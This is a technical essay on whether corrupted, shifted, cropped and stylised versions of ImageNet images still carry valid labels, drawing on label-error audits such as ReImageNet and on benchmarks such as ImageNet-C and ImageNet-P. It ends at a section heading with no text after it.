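### Is ImageNet-C still an unfamiliar test?

Li and colleagues built LAION-C because they believe ImageNet-C is no longer out-of-distribution for models trained on web images. They searched LAION-400M for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found photographs with similar noise, blur, weather and compression. They then compared models on 16-class versions of both benchmarks. Scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off, while those on LAION-C still varied widely. They also computed the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a network's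 internal features. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

This evidence makes it likely that ImageNet-C is the more familiar of the two, but it does not establish how much of the models' success comes from familiarity. A search shows that such pictures exist on the web, but not how many a model saw. Lower scores on LAION-C partly reflect its design, since its top level was tuned towards chance. The distance gives an order but no threshold at which images become unfamiliar, and the network that supplied the features was trained on captioned web images. A stronger test would be to train two models on web images, leaving the blurred and noisy pictures out of one training set, and compare their scores on ImageNet-C.

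For label preservation, the cause of the high scores matters less. If a model succeeds because it was trained on many noisy photographs, its correct answers still show that the class was recoverable, just as the fine-tuned network's do. If DINOv3's score of 19.6 is a mean corruption error, AlexNet's error rates of 56.5% to 92.3% imply that DINOv3's average error is between 11% and 18%. Corruption can therefore have made at most about that share of the benchmark's labels unrecoverable, and probably less, because some of the errors must come from ordinary mistakes and from labels that were wrong before corruption.

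The limit is much looser for severity 5 alone. If all of DINOv3's errors were at that severity, it would misclassify 55% to 90% of those images. The overall score is therefore consistent with most severity 5 labels being lost, although the errors are unlikely to be so concentrated.

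## Which label errors do corrupted benchmarks inherit from ImageNet?

ImageNet-C inherits some wrong labels from ImageNet, and each one appears 75 times, once for every corrupted copy of the image. The class "black-footed ferret" is an extreme case. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, had an expert check its 50 validation images and found that only one shows this species. Most of the others show domestic ferrets. ImageNet-C therefore contains 3,750 images labeled "black-footed ferret", of which only 75 are labeled correctly.

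Averaging over the 75 conditions doesn't reduce the effect of inherited label errors, because the same errors occur in every condition. The benchmark's 3.75 million image labels come from only 50,000 labelling decisions, and the score for a single class depends on 50 of them.

### ReImageNet

The most thorough check so far is ReImageNet, in which Volkov and colleagues relabel the whole validation set. They trained seven annotators in-house, most without special knowledge of the subjects they labelled. The annotators worked on groups of related classes, typically about seven classes at a time. They first looked through the pictures in each class and wrote a working definition. Software then suggested objects and likely classes, and the annotators drew a box around every object that stands out at first sight. They are now reviewing the images a second time with suggestions from newer multimodal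 models. In a pilot on difficult images, annotators who disagreed with GPT-4o accepted or incorporated its answer about half the time.

| What the image shows | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One ImageNet class, correctly labelled | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One ImageNet class, wrongly labelled | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several classes, including the labelled one | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several classes, but not the labelled one | 1,387 | 2.8% |
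| No ImageNet class | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The original label is wrong for 6,036 images, or about 12%, including the 3.8% that show no ImageNet class. Another 30.6% have a correct but incomplete label, which brings the share of multi-label images to 33.3%. Top-1 accuracy assumes that each image has one object and one right answer, which is true of only 57.4% of the images.

The 12% figure is least certain for animals, because the annotators relied on online resources to tell similar species apart. Volkov and colleagues also acknowledge that the software's suggestions may have influenced the annotators. The same research group wrote *Flaws of ImageNet*, so the two audits are not independent.

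To measure the effect on accuracy, Volkov and colleagues left out the images without an ImageNet class and counted an answer as right if it matched any valid label. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, and two other multimodal models gained 5 to 6 points. Networks trained on ImageNet's own labels gained much less, with the strongest, EVA-02, going from 91.33% to 91.38%.

EVA-02's tiny gain is surprising, since the new scoring accepts more answers. The gain is probably this small because EVA-02 also lost credit for matching labels that were wrong. Its accuracy on the original labels is 90.73% for all 50,000 images and 91.33% without the 1,886 that show no ImageNet class. If both figures use the same scoring rules, EVA-02 matches the original label on about 75% of those 1,886 images. The same calculation gives about 40% for GPT-5.4. EVA-02 presumably learned to reproduce ImageNet's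 labelling errors from training images with the same kinds of mistakes in their labels.

### Errors in other test sets

Volkov and colleagues also estimated errors in six test sets that use ImageNet's classes but have their own images. These are ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNetV2 (photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure), ImageNet-A (photographs that networks tend to misclassify), ObjectNet (objects in varied everyday settings) and CounterAnimal (animals, used to test reliance on misleading cues).

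The researchers estimated the label errors in these sets without relabelling the images. They took the images for which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, two models that tend to make different mistakes, predicted the same class. On ImageNet, the shared prediction is wrong for 4.74% of these images according to the new labels. On ImageNetV2, it differs from the set's own label for 11.15%. The researchers attribute the difference, 6.41% of 6,801 images or about 436, to wrong labels. For the other sets, they calculated the ImageNet rate only over the classes in each set.

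| Test set | Images | Shared answers | Contradict the set's labels | Wrong on ImageNet | Estimated mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 6,801 | 11.15% | 4.74% | 436 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 3,541 | 14.80% | 2.57% | 433 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 22,622 | 4.99% | 2.97% | 456 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 33,120 | 13.38% | 4.74% | 2,861 |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 11,916 | 8.96% | 5.30% | 436 |
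| CounterAnimal | 13,334 | 10,444 | 4.76% | 1.95% | 293 |

These numbers are better read as rough estimates. Volkov and colleagues call them lower bounds and conclude that the errors are 1.7 to 5.8 times as common as on ImageNet, but both claims are too strong. The method assumes that when two models agree, they are as reliable on the new images as on ImageNet, which is doubtful for pictures chosen because they fool networks, or for sketches without colour. The comparison is also uneven, because an answer on ImageNet counts as right if it names any object shown, while the other sets mostly accept a single label. On those sets, a correct answer that names a second object looks like a labelling error.

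The paper argues that ImageNet-C, ImageNet-P and two other sets that reuse ImageNet's photographs inherit its label errors because the labels come with the photographs, but it doesn't test this. The argument is enough for ImageNet-C, where each source label is reused 75 times. If 6,036 source labels are wrong, then so are 452,700 of the 3.75 million inherited labels, not counting any that the corruption itself invalidated.

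### Why earlier audits found different error rates

Four earlier audits also checked validation labels, and their methods go a long way towards explaining their results.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, produced the ReaL ("reassessed") labels. Six models proposed labels for every image. For about half the dataset, all six agreed with the original label, and the researchers kept it without human review, so a mistake that all six models had learned would have gone unnoticed. For the other images, five crowd workers judged whether each proposed label was present, and for animals the original label counted as a sixth vote.

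For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), three of the researchers reviewed every answer that 72 networks gave for 20,000 validation images. The team compiled a 400-page guide to the classes and consulted a dog-show judge. They accepted any label that could reasonably apply, so they rejected few of the original labels. For an unidentifiable stretch of water, for example, they accepted both "lakeshore" and "seashore".

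In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) had untrained crowd workers choose exactly one label for each object in 10,000 images. The original label was rejected if most workers preferred another, such as a similar breed of terrier, a rule that produces many rejections.

The table compares these audits with ReImageNet on the same measures, calculated from image counts that Volkov and colleagues published for all four.

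| Audit | Several classes | Original label rejected | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues (ReaL) | 15% | 9% | 6% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 18% | 2% | 2% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 22% | 15% | 3% |
| Volkov and colleagues (ReImageNet) | 33% | 8% | 4% |

The fourth earlier audit, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), used a ResNet-50 to flag 5,440 suspicious labels and showed each image to five crowd workers, who confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the validation set. Experts then reviewed a sample of the unflagged images and found problems in 16% of them, which raised the overall estimate to about 20%.

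The 20% estimate includes images whose original label is correct but which also show a second class. These make up 597 of the confirmed errors and 9.1% of the unflagged sample. Without them, the estimate falls to about 11%, close to ReImageNet's 12%. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two audits therefore comes from different definitions of an error.

Multi-label rates also depend on how thoroughly annotators search each image. At first, ReImageNet's annotators had to mark every visible object, including some only a few dozen pixels across, and Volkov and colleagues partly attribute their high rate to this requirement. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites another evaluation in which 40% to 60% of the sampled images had several labels.

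Some rates depend on what the class names mean. Kisel and colleagues report that every validation image labelled "canoe" shows a kayak, for which ImageNet has no class. By the dictionary, all 50 labels are wrong. If annotators redefine the class to fit its pictures, as ReImageNet's often did, all 50 are right. (Whether a toy or a drawing counts as a member of the class is a similar decision.)

The audits also disagree about individual images. Kisel and colleagues compared the earlier audits and found that 57.2% of the validation images had been checked in more than one, but only 33% of the validation set had the same labels in every audit that covered the image. The original label was correct for nearly 94% of that third. A corrected label is therefore often one of several defensible choices, although some errors, such as those involving the ferrets, are beyond reasonable dispute.

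### Corruption can change which object a model names

Corruption makes multi-label images more troublesome because it doesn't affect all the objects equally. One validation photograph described by Shankar and colleagues is labeled "picket fence", but the fence is in the background, behind a wedding party whose suits, bow tie and gown belong to other ImageNet classes.

Suppose that each picket is eight pixels wide. Defocus blur at level 5 then merges the pickets into a pale band, while the gown keeps its shape. A network might answer "picket fence" for the clean photograph and "gown" for the blurred one. The second answer correctly names something that is still visible, but the score shows a right answer that blur turned into a wrong one, which is exactly what a robustness failure looks like. (A crop can have the same effect by cutting the fence off.)

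Networks favour large objects. On multi-label images, the models that Volkov and colleagues tested named the class of the largest box 50% to 59% of the time and the class of the fifth largest only 8% to 10% of the time. Networks have also learned which object ImageNet tends to label. Desktop computers usually appear with a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Beyer and colleagues calculated that choosing at random among the valid labels would match ImageNet's label, "desktop computer", on about 30% of that class's images. VGG-16, a network from 2014, matched it on 60%, and a much stronger network matched it on 71%.

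Tsipras and colleagues found 2,156 multi-object images in their sample of 10,000, and in 650 of them most annotators chose something other than the labelled object as the main one. These 650 images, or 6.5% of the sample, are the most exposed to the picket-fence problem. If a model named the labelled object in every clean version and the main object in every blurred one, these images alone would add 6.5 points to its error. That is much less than the 47 points that Gaussian noise adds for ResNet-50, but it would be a large share of the error for a model that averages between 11% and 18% on ImageNet-C, as DINOv3 appears to.

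A model can also be marked correct for an object that corruption has hidden. A "pickelhaube" is a spiked Prussian helmet, and photographs of one often show a military uniform as well. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that models use the uniform as a clue to the helmet label. If blur hides the helmet but not the uniform, a model that relies on this clue is still marked correct. None of the audits relabelled corrupted copies, so it is unknown how these false successes compare with the false failures.

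### When the exact class disappears before the broad one

Blur can make similar dog breeds impossible to tell apart. ImageNet has separate classes for Norfolk and Norwich terriers, which look much alike except that a Norfolk's ears fold over and a Norwich's stand up. If the tip of an ear is ten pixels wide, defocus blur at level 5 removes this difference, but top-1 accuracy still penalises confusing the two breeds as much as predicting an unrelated class such as "teapot".

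Such distinctions are difficult even on clean images. Shankar and colleagues had five trained people label 2,000 images, half of them from ImageNetV2, choosing among all 1,000 classes. All five got the same ten images wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey, yet the best of them was over 99% accurate on the 590 classes of inanimate objects. The dog labels may well be right even where nobody could confirm them from the picture, because many come from descriptions that the owners wrote.

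Some animals cannot be identified even in the clean ImageNet image. The expert who worked with Kisel and colleagues could not identify the animal in 30% of the "mink" images because it was blurred, partly hidden or too far away. The ImageNet-C copies of these images are therefore unfair test items at every severity level.

Near-synonyms are a different problem because more detail can't show which label is correct. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook" computers, and for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Kisel and colleagues list 151 classes that are near-synonyms, overlap, contain one another or usually appear together. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, correctly classifies 73.5% of the validation images in these classes and 86.6% of those in other classes.

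A network trained on ImageNet can still do better than chance on such a pair by using incidental differences between the two sets of photographs. Suppose it assigns 70% of portable computers to the right one of the two classes, and noise then hides those differences. Its accuracy drops to 50%, even if it still recognises every image as a portable computer.

### Do inherited errors cancel out?

One defence of ImageNet-C is that a wrong label hurts a model equally before and after corruption, so it disappears when researchers subtract one score from the other. This is true under one condition. If w is the share of wrong labels, then

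measured fall in accuracy = (1 − w) × (fall on correctly labelled images) + w × (fall in matches with wrong labels)

Suppose 120 of 1,000 photographs have a wrong label. Of the 880 with correct labels, models A and B each classify 800 correctly when the images are clean and 600 when they are corrupted. The two models differ only on the 120 mislabeled photographs.

- Model A names the true object in all 120 photographs, clean or corrupted, and so never matches the wrong label.
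- Model B gives the wrong label for 90 of the clean photographs and 30 of the corrupted ones. It names the true object in another 30 in both conditions.

| | Clean | Corrupted | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, original labels | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Model A, corrected labels | 92% | 72% | 20 points |
| Model B, original labels | 89% | 63% | 26 points |
| Model B, corrected labels | 83% | 63% | 20 points |

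The label errors cancel exactly for model A but not for model B. Model B reproduces wrong labels less often on corrupted images than on clean ones, which adds six points to its measured loss of robustness. On corrupted images, B scores higher than A under the original labels, 63% to 60%, but A scores nine points higher under the corrected labels.

Model B's behaviour on clean images is realistic, because 90 out of 120 matches the 75% rate that EVA-02's figures imply for images without an ImageNet object. Its behaviour on corrupted images is invented, since nobody seems to have measured this. Northcutt and colleagues provide further evidence from a comparison of 34 networks on the mislabelled images for which crowd workers had agreed on a better label. NASNet, a large network, came first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first.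 Part of this reversal may come from the method, because a ResNet-50 had flagged the images and proposed the new labels, which favours similar networks. On the full validation set, correcting the labels left the rankings largely unchanged.

Label problems can account for part of the accuracy gap between two sets of photographs. Top-1 accuracy is about 11 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, even for the best models. Shankar and colleagues found that multi-label scoring shrinks this gap to between 5 and 8 points. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the gap to ImageNetV2's larger share of multi-label images. The remaining gap seems to reflect a real weakness in the models, since the five human labellers did about equally well on both sets. The share of multi-label images cannot differ in this way in ImageNet-C,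 because the clean and corrupted images are the same photographs. If label errors don't cancel out when clean and corrupted accuracy are compared, the cause must be changes in the models' answers.

Label errors that cancel when one score is subtracted from another can still distort a ratio, such as ImageNet-C's corruption error. The clean accuracies that Beyer and colleagues report show this.

| Clean error | Original labels | ReaL labels |
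|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.6% | 37.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 17.1% |
| Difference | 19.7 points | 20.1 points |
| ResNet-50 as a share of AlexNet | 55% | 46% |

Relabelling lowers both errors by nearly the same amount, so the difference between the networks hardly changes, but their ratio falls by nine points. The mean corruption error also divides one model's error by another's, so it can shift even if label errors affect every model equally. The relative version removes a constant offset but does not correct for a model like B, whose agreement with wrong labels changes under corruption.

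## Do small shifts, rotations and crops leave the label unchanged?

Label preservation is easiest to defend when a photograph shifts sideways by one pixel. In an image 224 pixels wide, the shift removes one column of pixels at one edge, adds a new column at the other, and leaves the rest of the content unchanged. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog, yet classifiers often change their predictions. Larger shifts, rotations and crops remove more of the picture, and at some point a changed prediction may be correct.

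### Why one pixel matters to a network

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image. If the image moves by one pixel, the filters' responses move by one pixel too, so their total over the image should stay the same. Most networks lose this property because they downsample. To save computation, they repeatedly discard some of the responses, often every second one in each direction.

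Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives the example of the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max-pooling, a common kind of downsampling, keeps the larger value of each pair, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row moves by one position, every pair contains a 0 and a 1, so the result is 1, 1, 1, 1, and the next layer receives a uniform pattern instead of an alternating one. This is aliasing, which happens when samples are too far apart to capture a pattern. It also makes wheels in films seem to turn backwards.

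Each downsampling step multiplies the effect of the earlier ones. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, put the combined factor at 60 for InceptionResNetV2. Its design therefore guarantees the same answer only for shifts by multiples of 60 pixels in both directions, or one possible shift in 3,600. Vision transformers have a similar weakness because they cut the image into fixed square patches. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, attribute regular swings in the confidence of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, to these patches as an image shifts horizontally.

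The textbook remedy is to blur a signal before discarding samples. In Zhang's example, blurring brings the two outputs much closer together, at 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. With his strongest blur filter, ResNet-50 predicted the same class for two shifted versions of an image 2.1 percentage points more often. Accuracy on unshifted images also rose slightly.

Blurring cannot fully solve the problem because networks also contain nonlinear steps. Azulay and Weiss show this with two signals that are identical except for a shift of one position. After blurring and downsampling, the signals become 0, 4, 4, 0 and 1, 6, 1, 0, which both sum to 8. If the next step passes on only values above 5, the sums become 0 and 6.

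### How often the answers change

Azulay and Weiss tested six networks on 1,000 ImageNet validation images. In their crop test, they cut a random square out of each photograph, then moved the square diagonally by one pixel. In another test, they shrank the photograph to 100 pixels along its shorter side, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. In one variant of this test, they filled the background with colours from the photograph. In another, they enlarged the photograph by one pixel instead of moving it.

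The results depended on the test and the version of the network. One software package's ResNet-50 changed its top answer for 14% of the crops and 29% of the photographs on a black background, while another package's ResNet-50 did so for 6% and 20%.

Azulay and Weiss inspected pairs of images from each test and found the differences imperceptible and the objects as recognisable as before. They ran no recognition experiment, but their inspection is adequate evidence for a shift of one pixel. It is weaker evidence for shrinking, since a photograph 100 pixels across may no longer show what distinguishes two breeds of terrier. Both pictures in a pair have still lost the same detail, so the loss cannot justify different answers.

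The networks were most stable on images that resembled their training images. Photographers tend to centre the subject and fill the frame with it. For such typical pictures, the chance of a changed answer was close to zero, but for the least typical ones it approached 30%. Atypical photographs often show a distant object among several others, so some of the changes may be between two correct labels. That cannot explain all the changes, because shrinking the same photographs from about 220 to 100 pixels raised the rate of changed answers from roughly 10% to 30% without adding any objects.

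Shifman and Weiss took more care to ensure that shifts preserved the label. The usual way to prepare an ImageNet photograph is to resize it to 256 pixels and crop out a 224-pixel square. They used 1,000 images in which the labelled object appears in every possible crop of that size, so no shift could remove it from view. The table shows how often the predicted class changed.

| Model | After a random 1-pixel shift | After the worst 1-pixel shift | After the worst shift of up to 9 pixels |
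|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 30.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 34.8% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.8% |
| AFC | 1.0% | 2.7% | 12.3% |

ConvNeXt-L is a large convolutional network, and AFC is a network built to resist aliasing. The paper's headline figure is much higher, at about 40%. This is the share of images whose internal representation changes significantly after a one-pixel shift in models such as DINOv2. Shifman and Weiss obtained it by using the representation to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class. They counted a shift as a failure if it led to a different picture, even though both pictures had the right label. The 40% therefore measures how stable the representation is, and the table is the better guide to classification.

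These figures describe models available by early 2024, so they are not estimates for current ones. They show that training on billions of images had not removed the problem by then.

### ImageNet-P compares answers with each other

ImageNet-P measures this kind of instability without using the labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich turned each validation photograph into sequences of more than 30 frames, one sequence for each of ten kinds of change. In the translation sequences, for instance, the picture slides from right to left by one pixel per frame. The score for one kind of change is the flip probability:

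flip probability = (number of times the top answer changes between neighbouring frames) / (number of neighbouring pairs)

Noise frames have no natural order, so each noisy frame is compared with the clean first frame. A model's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate is the average of these rates over the ten kinds of change.

A wrong ImageNet label cannot directly affect the flip probability, because the formula doesn't contain the label. But a low flip probability is not evidence of accuracy, since a model that answers "teapot" for every frame scores zero. The score also depends on the assumption that the right answer stays the same from one frame to the next. If it does, and only one answer is right, every flip means that the model was wrong on at least one of the two frames.

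The label can change over a whole sequence of shifts. Thirty one-pixel steps move the picture by 13% of its width, which is enough to push a small bird at the edge out of the frame. The benchmark then penalises a model that reasonably stops answering "bird". However, one change of answer in 30 steps adds only 3.3 percentage points to the flip probability of that sequence. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that ResNet-18 has a flip probability of 15.6% when the picture changes in scale. That is between four and five flips in 30 steps, so an object that leaves the frame once cannot account for most of them.

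Changes in a model's prediction are harder to interpret when a photograph has several valid labels. Kisel and colleagues show one labelled "computer mouse" that contains objects from at least 11 other ImageNet classes, including a monitor, a desk and a printer. A model that alternates between "monitor" and "desk" on this photograph is unstable, but both answers are right. The same is true of a model that alternates between near-synonyms such as "laptop" and "notebook". The flip probability is therefore a sound measure of consistency but an imperfect measure of recognition errors.

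### Rotation and the search for the worst case

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) combined shifts with rotations and searched for a version of each photograph that a network would misclassify. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 24 pixels in an image 299 pixels wide. They tested every combination of five horizontal positions, five vertical positions and 31 angles, or 775 versions of each photograph. A network received credit for a photograph only if it classified all 775 versions correctly.

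The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 that classified 76.0% of the unaltered images correctly.

| Allowed changes | Random version | Worst version on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 73.2% | 60.4% |
| Rotations | 67.9% | 45.0% |
| Both | 63.4% | 31.4% |

Lost labels matter much more when the test searches for the worst case. If just one of the 775 versions of a photograph cut the bird out of the picture, an ideal model's average accuracy on that photograph would fall by 0.13 percentage points, but its worst-case score would change from right to wrong. Engstrom and colleagues chose their limits to keep the pictures visually similar, but did not test whether people could still recognise the objects.

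Rotating a square photograph by 30 degrees moves about 15% of it outside the frame, all from the corners. Adding the largest shift in both directions raises this to about 18%. A large object in the middle will mostly remain visible, but a small one in a corner may not.

Engstrom and colleagues also tested whether missing content explained the failures. They surrounded each photograph with a black border wide enough to keep all of it in view and trained a network on pictures of this kind. Worst-case accuracy was even lower, at 15.4%. Since these transformations removed nothing from view, lost labels cannot be the main reason for the failures. (The two accuracies are not directly comparable, because the border also makes the photograph smaller.)

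A network trained on transformed images provides further evidence that most labels survive. For each training image, Engstrom and colleagues drew ten random versions and trained a ResNet-50 on the one it classified worst. The trained network correctly classified 52.8% of the test images in all 775 versions on the grid, compared with 76.1% of unaltered images. The label was therefore recoverable in every version for at least half of the photographs. The true share is probably much higher, because the network also misclassified some unaltered images.

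A high score is poor evidence of robustness if the search for damaging transformations was weak. A search that followed the network's gradient, the usual way to find damaging pixel changes, left the standard network's accuracy at 63.1%, while the grid search lowered it to 31.4%. The angles that cause mistakes are scattered, so a step-by-step search easily gets stuck. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirms that the grid finds the most failures. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) reports the same weakness in gradient search when testing systems that estimate an aircraft's position from camera images. For camera rolls of 2 to 30 degrees, gradient search did no better than random search.

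### When rotation changes the right answer

A handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9. The original label is then wrong, and a model that still predicts "6" has made an error of excessive invariance. An arrow on a road sign changes from "straight ahead" to "turn right" after only a quarter turn.

Engstrom and colleagues' 30-degree rotation limit avoids this problem for digits. On MNIST, their best-trained single network classified 97.9% of the test digits correctly at every combination of rotation and shift in the grid, which included shifts of up to three pixels. Almost all digits therefore keep a recoverable label within that range. The standard network scored only 26.0%, so its failures were mostly model errors and not changes in the label.

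Most ImageNet classes don't depend on the object's orientation. In laboratory experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, people could still name most of the objects in photographs rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. This supports keeping the label after large rotations, but only for the 16 broad classes tested.

### What fills the empty space?

A shift or rotation leaves part of the frame without original pixels, and how researchers fill that part can affect both the model and the label.

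A cyclic shift moves pixels pushed off one side of an image to the opposite side. No information is lost, so any change in the network's prediction must come from the network or from the new arrangement of the pixels. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) uses cyclic shifts, with networks that also treat opposite edges as neighbours, to separate the effects of downsampling from those of the border. Its ImageNet shifts go up to 32 pixels. A long cyclic shift can still make a picture look unnatural, for example by cutting a dog in two and putting its head on the far side of its tail.

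When a camera turns slightly, part of the scene leaves the view and something new enters, so the shift isn't cyclic. AFC's prediction stays exactly the same after a cyclic shift of whole pixels, but for 2.7% of the images, Shifman and Weiss still found a one-pixel camera-like shift that changed it.

Filling the empty corners of a rotated image with black is simple but creates hard edges that rarely occur in photographs. Mirror padding fills them with a reflection of the picture, which looks less abrupt but may duplicate the beak of a bird near the border. Engstrom and colleagues found that accuracy fell significantly when they trained a network with one kind of padding and tested it with the other. Part of the accuracy lost under rotation can therefore come from how the corners are filled, although the padding doesn't make the label wrong.

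### Crops can remove the object or change the subject

Crops put labels at greater risk because they can discard any part of the picture. The photographs in ImageNet-C's released files were cropped before they were corrupted. The standard central crop scales the shorter side to 256 pixels and keeps the middle 224 × 224. For a 500 × 375 photograph, this leaves about 57% of the area and removes roughly the outer sixth on the left and on the right.

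The original annotators judged the whole photograph. If the labelled object stood at the far left, cropping may have removed it from all 75 corrupted copies, including the mildest. Researchers could count such cases using the object boxes in ReImageNet. They normally measure clean accuracy on the same crop, so the effect of a missing object, like that of a wrong label, partly cancels out when they calculate the fall in accuracy.

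A crop can also make a different label more appropriate. Kisel and colleagues point out that some ImageNet classes are parts of others. A sports car has a "car wheel", and a computer keyboard usually has a "space bar". As a crop narrows to the wheel, the best label changes from "sports car" to "car wheel", although every pixel still belongs to the car. There is no exact point at which this happens, and a benchmark that keeps only the uncropped image's label will penalise one of two reasonable answers.

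Shifman and Weiss's method for stabilizing a network's answers helps estimate how much of a photograph a crop can remove before the label is lost. Their program scores every possible 140-pixel square within a 224-pixel image by a fixed rule and gives only the highest-scoring square to the network. A slightly shifted photograph usually yields the same square, so the answer stays the same. In one version, the scores come from a random filter that isn't trained to recognize objects, so the square's position is essentially arbitrary.

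Such a square has 39% of the image's area, but DINOv2's accuracy fell only from 84.1% to 82.7%. The label could therefore be recovered from most of these crops. ConvNeXt-L's accuracy fell more, from 83.5% to 78.1%. The result applies only to images whose object was visible in every 224-pixel crop, which excludes many small objects near the edge. DINOv2 may also have used the background when the square missed part of the object.

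Human recognition can fail abruptly as a crop gets smaller. In *Atoms of Recognition in Human and Computer Vision*, Ullman and colleagues (2016) looked for minimal recognisable images, the smallest pieces of photographs that people can still identify. Recognition collapses when such a piece is cropped slightly more. The lost strip might contain the only contour linking an eye to a beak. Two crops of almost the same size can therefore differ in whether they preserve the label, so no fixed percentage of the area can separate good test items from bad ones.

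### Crops in training

Random crops are also standard in training, so that the network learns to recognise objects in different positions and sizes. The usual settings allow crops as small as 8% of the photograph and keep the original label for all of them. Yun and colleagues (2021) found in *Re-labeling ImageNet* that some crops miss the labelled object entirely, so a network can be trained to label a patch of lawn "dog".

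Random cropping still helps overall. When Engstrom and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 without it, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 70.8% on unaltered images and from 31.4% to 16.5% in the worst-case test. Training can tolerate some wrong labels if the remaining examples are useful enough, but in a test set each wrong label directly affects the score, regardless of the other examples.

*Soft Augmentation for Image Classification* (Liu et al., 2023) replaces the fixed training label with one that depends on the crop. The more of the image a crop removes, the lower the target confidence in the original class. With 1,000 classes, the target might fall from close to 100% when the crop removes almost nothing towards 0.1%, which is chance level, when almost nothing is left.

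A graded label fits the evidence on crops better than one that is either fully right or absent. The amount removed is only a rough guide to how much the label should change, because half of a photograph may be empty lawn while a much smaller part contains the dog's whole head.

### Ranges in which the label can stay fixed

The limits below refer to photographs with a correct label and a recognisable object before the transformation.

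| Transformation | Range that the evidence supports | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by one pixel | practically all photographs | geometry and inspection of image pairs |
| Longer shift | any distance that keeps the whole object in view | known object positions |
| Rotation up to 30 degrees | almost all digits; at least half of ImageNet photographs and probably many more | networks that were right on all 775 versions |
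| Quarter or half turn | broad object classes, but not digits or arrows | human tests with 16 classes |
| Crop | often down to about 39% of the area if the object is large or central; no safe limit for small objects | DINOv2's accuracy on 140-pixel squares |

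## Do stylised, drawn and cue-conflict images still show the labelled object?

Unlike shifts and crops, some benchmark transformations change an object's surface while keeping the object in view. They may repaint a photograph in the style of a painting, reduce it to an outline, or give a cat the skin of an elephant. Whether the label still applies depends on what made the object recognisable, such as the outline of a bicycle or the pattern of a honeycomb.

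### How Stylized-ImageNet is made

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made one stylised copy of every ImageNet training and validation photograph, using the style of a painting picked at random from a set of 79,434. Each copy keeps its photograph's label in the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet.

The method is called adaptive instance normalisation. A network first converts the photograph and the painting into feature maps, which are grids recording how strongly some visual pattern, such as a diagonal stroke, occurs at each position. For each map of the photograph, the program then calculates

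new value = (old value − photo mean) / photo spread × painting spread + painting mean

where the spread is the standard deviation over all positions. A second network turns the altered maps back into a picture. Suppose a photograph's map has the values 2, 2, 6 and 6 at four positions, so its mean is 4 and its spread is 2. If the painting's map has a mean of 10 and a spread of 1, the new values are 9, 9, 11 and 11. The overall level now comes from the painting, but the pattern is still stronger on the right. Applied to hundreds of maps, this replaces fur with brushstrokes and leaves the animal roughly where it was.

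The 2018 paper has no experiment in which people name the objects in Stylized-ImageNet, but it reports results for networks trained on the repainted images. The table gives top-5 accuracy in percent for networks trained and tested on the same kind of image. The last three networks, called BagNets, see only small patches and cannot use the arrangement of distant parts.

| Network | Photographs | Repainted images |
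|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0 | 10.0 |

The program chose the paintings without regard to class, so ResNet-50's 79.0% must come from class information that survived the repainting. A ResNet-50 trained only on photographs scores 16.4% on the same images, so most of its errors are not due to lost labels. Small patches were nearly enough for BagNets to classify photographs but are almost useless after repainting, which confirms that the surviving information lies mainly in the larger layout.

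Top-5 accuracy is a lenient test of whether the label is preserved, though. If a network lists five similar terrier breeds, its answer counts as correct when the labelled breed is among them, even if the repainting has made all five look alike. The 79.0% therefore shows that the approximate class is usually recoverable, but it is much weaker evidence that the exact class is.

### Classes that depend on their surface

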